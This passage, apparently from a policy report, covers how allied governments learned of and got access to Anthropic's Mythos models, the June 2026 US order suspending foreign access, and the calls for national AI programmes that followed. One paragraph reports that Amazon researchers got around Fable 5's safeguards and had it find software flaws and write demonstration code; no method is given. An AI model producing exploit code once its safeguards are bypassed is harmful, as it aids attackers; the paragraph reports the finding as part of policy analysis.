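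On 2 June Anthropic announced that Glasswing would grow from around 50 organisations to about 200, in more than 15 countries. The new countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to the Free Press Journal. By then, South Korea's science ministry was asking companies and experts whether Mythos had made its national model competition too small.

The UAE was not on that list, which may have been incomplete, and no public statement shows that its government tested Mythos or received a briefing. MGX may have heard something as an investor in Anthropic, but anything it heard has not been made public.

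The table shows what is publicly known. "Some organisations" means that Anthropic admitted members from that country, but the government may not have been among them.

| Government | National programme | Testing or cyber body | First known access to a Mythos model | Main source of knowledge in April and May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sovereign AI fund | AISI | April | Its own tests |
| Germany | JUPITER, OpenGPT-X | BSI | Some organisations, June | A meeting with Anthropic |
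| EU | EuroHPC, EUROPA | ENISA | September, after an offer in June | Talks with Anthropic |
| France | Mistral | ANSSI, INESIA | Some organisations, June | Indirect accounts |
| Japan | LLM-jp, GENIAC, Noetra | AI safety institute | June | The US Treasury, GPT-5.5 |
| India | Sarvam, BharatGen | CERT-In, AI safety institute | Some organisations, June | Meetings with Anthropic |
| South Korea | Model competition | AI safety institute | Some organisations, June | The announcement, experts |
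| UAE | Falcon, K2, MGX | No known role | None known | Not public |

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), late on Friday evening in Europe and early on Saturday in Tokyo. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

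A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including one from Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate a flaw, and every other model tested could do that too.

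Allies knew a good deal about Fable 5 but, as far as is known, nothing about the American government's plan to issue the order. AISI had helped to attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It is hard to see how any other government could have learned of the decision through its own AI programme, a stake in Anthropic or even a testing agreement, because the company itself seems to have had almost no notice.

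Lawyers could have told other governments that the United States could restrict foreign access to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how, in January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, with easier access for eighteen close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but the law behind it remained in force. People were surprised that the government used that law to block access to a running model, since foreigners' use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. The government also made no exception for allies at first.

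Britain asked for an exemption, but The Next Web reported that a source close to President Trump had told a British newspaper there was "zero chance" of one. The order also disrupted American work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

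Access came back in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to an approved set of them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter filter. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait while Anthropic and the US government discussed who should get Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised the US government, but no others, earlier access to future models, staff to help with government tests and quick warnings about ways around the safeguards.

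### Why governments answered with plans to build

Politicians abroad mostly took the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too much on the United States. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A German member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety before building competitive AI. Nolan (2026) collected these reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, and none of them includes a complaint that a government had understood the model too poorly.

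The French AI and Digital Council also changed its emphasis. After Mythos it had asked mainly for better evaluation, but in its June note it argued that France and Europe must build their own frontier research, using a share of the computing power of machines such as JUPITER. It added that data centres on French soil wouldn't stop Washington from switching off an American service. The Council also suspected that American companies exaggerate catastrophic risks to keep control of the technology. That suspicion may sometimes be justified, and it is another reason to want independent tests.

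The history of satellite navigation helps to explain the reaction. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that this was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Promises of access weren't enough, because a later government could break them. The same is true of AI after June 2026, even though the shutdown lasted less than three weeks. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells the alternatives allied governments would need, told Axios that the allies had concluded they should work with the American system where they can, and added, "We'll build around what we can't" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

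The European Commission had already presented its package for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. It set a target of €422 billion in public and private investment over ten years. The shutdown increased support for such plans. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, doubted that Europe should join an expensive race to close a gap that might be only a few percentage points, and preferred smaller, more efficient models. The government tests of Kimi K3 a month later showed a much larger gap, at least in hacking.

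A national model is a sensible response to losing access, if it is good enough to work with. But in April governments needed to know what someone else's model could do, and a national model wouldn't have given them that information.

### When Britain lost its early look

Testers also depend on access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AISI, although comparable American organisations received it. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, but OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, so this may have been an isolated decision.

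Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "is unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, replied in effect that governments should make testing compulsory. Britain could pass such a law for models sold in Britain, but the law would have little effect on a model that an American company shares only with American customers.

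### What eight cases can show

Of the eight governments in the table, only Britain's, which had by far the largest testing institute, tested Mythos in April. That fits the view that governments learn more from testing models than from building them. It isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking Britain at random.

Alliance ties could also explain the choice. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Canada also has a national champion in Cohere, but it was not reported to have Mythos in April, so membership alone wasn't enough then. Membership may have counted for more by June, since Katayama mentioned an earlier disclosure about Five Eyes access and thought it had made Japan's request harder for the Americans.

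Anthropic's choices also affected who got access to Mythos. It already knew AISI's testers, and it told reporters that some of the governments asking for the model might lack the expertise to evaluate it safely. AISI's skill may therefore have helped Britain get access. American politics limited Anthropic's choices. In late April the White House opposed a plan to expand Glasswing to 120 organisations, partly because it feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both them and the US government.

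National model programmes play little part in any of these explanations. Organisations in France, South Korea and India, which had all put great effort into their programmes, got access in the same expansion as organisations in Australia, which is little known for its national models. A programme might still have helped in ways that never became public, and this is a serious possibility for the UAE.

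### Whether programmes helped governments read the news

South Korea can make the best case that its programme helped it interpret Mythos, but the ministry concluded that its own competition was too small. The competition didn't give officials a better idea of how dangerous Mythos was. The British evaluation was much more useful for that.

In France, the national champion and the cyber agency held similar views of Mythos. Strubel spoke first, so he can't have taken his view from Mensch's testimony, but both may have picked it up from the same public debate. France had Europe's strongest AI company, yet two of the country's best-informed witnesses told deputies that Mythos was roughly what one should have expected, and neither discussed the one independent test. Germany and Ireland, which had weaker AI companies or none, treated Mythos as a bigger change. This single comparison proves very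 little, but it doesn't support the idea that having a national champion makes a government more alert.

Strubel made a better argument for learning by doing, though it was about cloud computing. A French company, S3NS, runs Google's cloud software for sensitive customers, and its staff can read the source code and test each update before installing it. He thought that mastering American technology this way helps France analyse and understand it. Nobody outside Anthropic had that kind of access to Mythos. Staff at a public laboratory have similar access to open-weight models, which they can take apart and run without safeguards.

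That could have been useful in June, when the technical question was whether the Amazon researchers had unlocked something dangerous or something that cheaper models could already do. A few engineers with a copy of the report, an open-weight model and a small part of a national supercomputer could have repeated Anthropic's comparison within days. Their government could then have taken its own evidence to Washington instead of Anthropic's. No ally is publicly known to have done this, and it isn't clear that any of them had the report.
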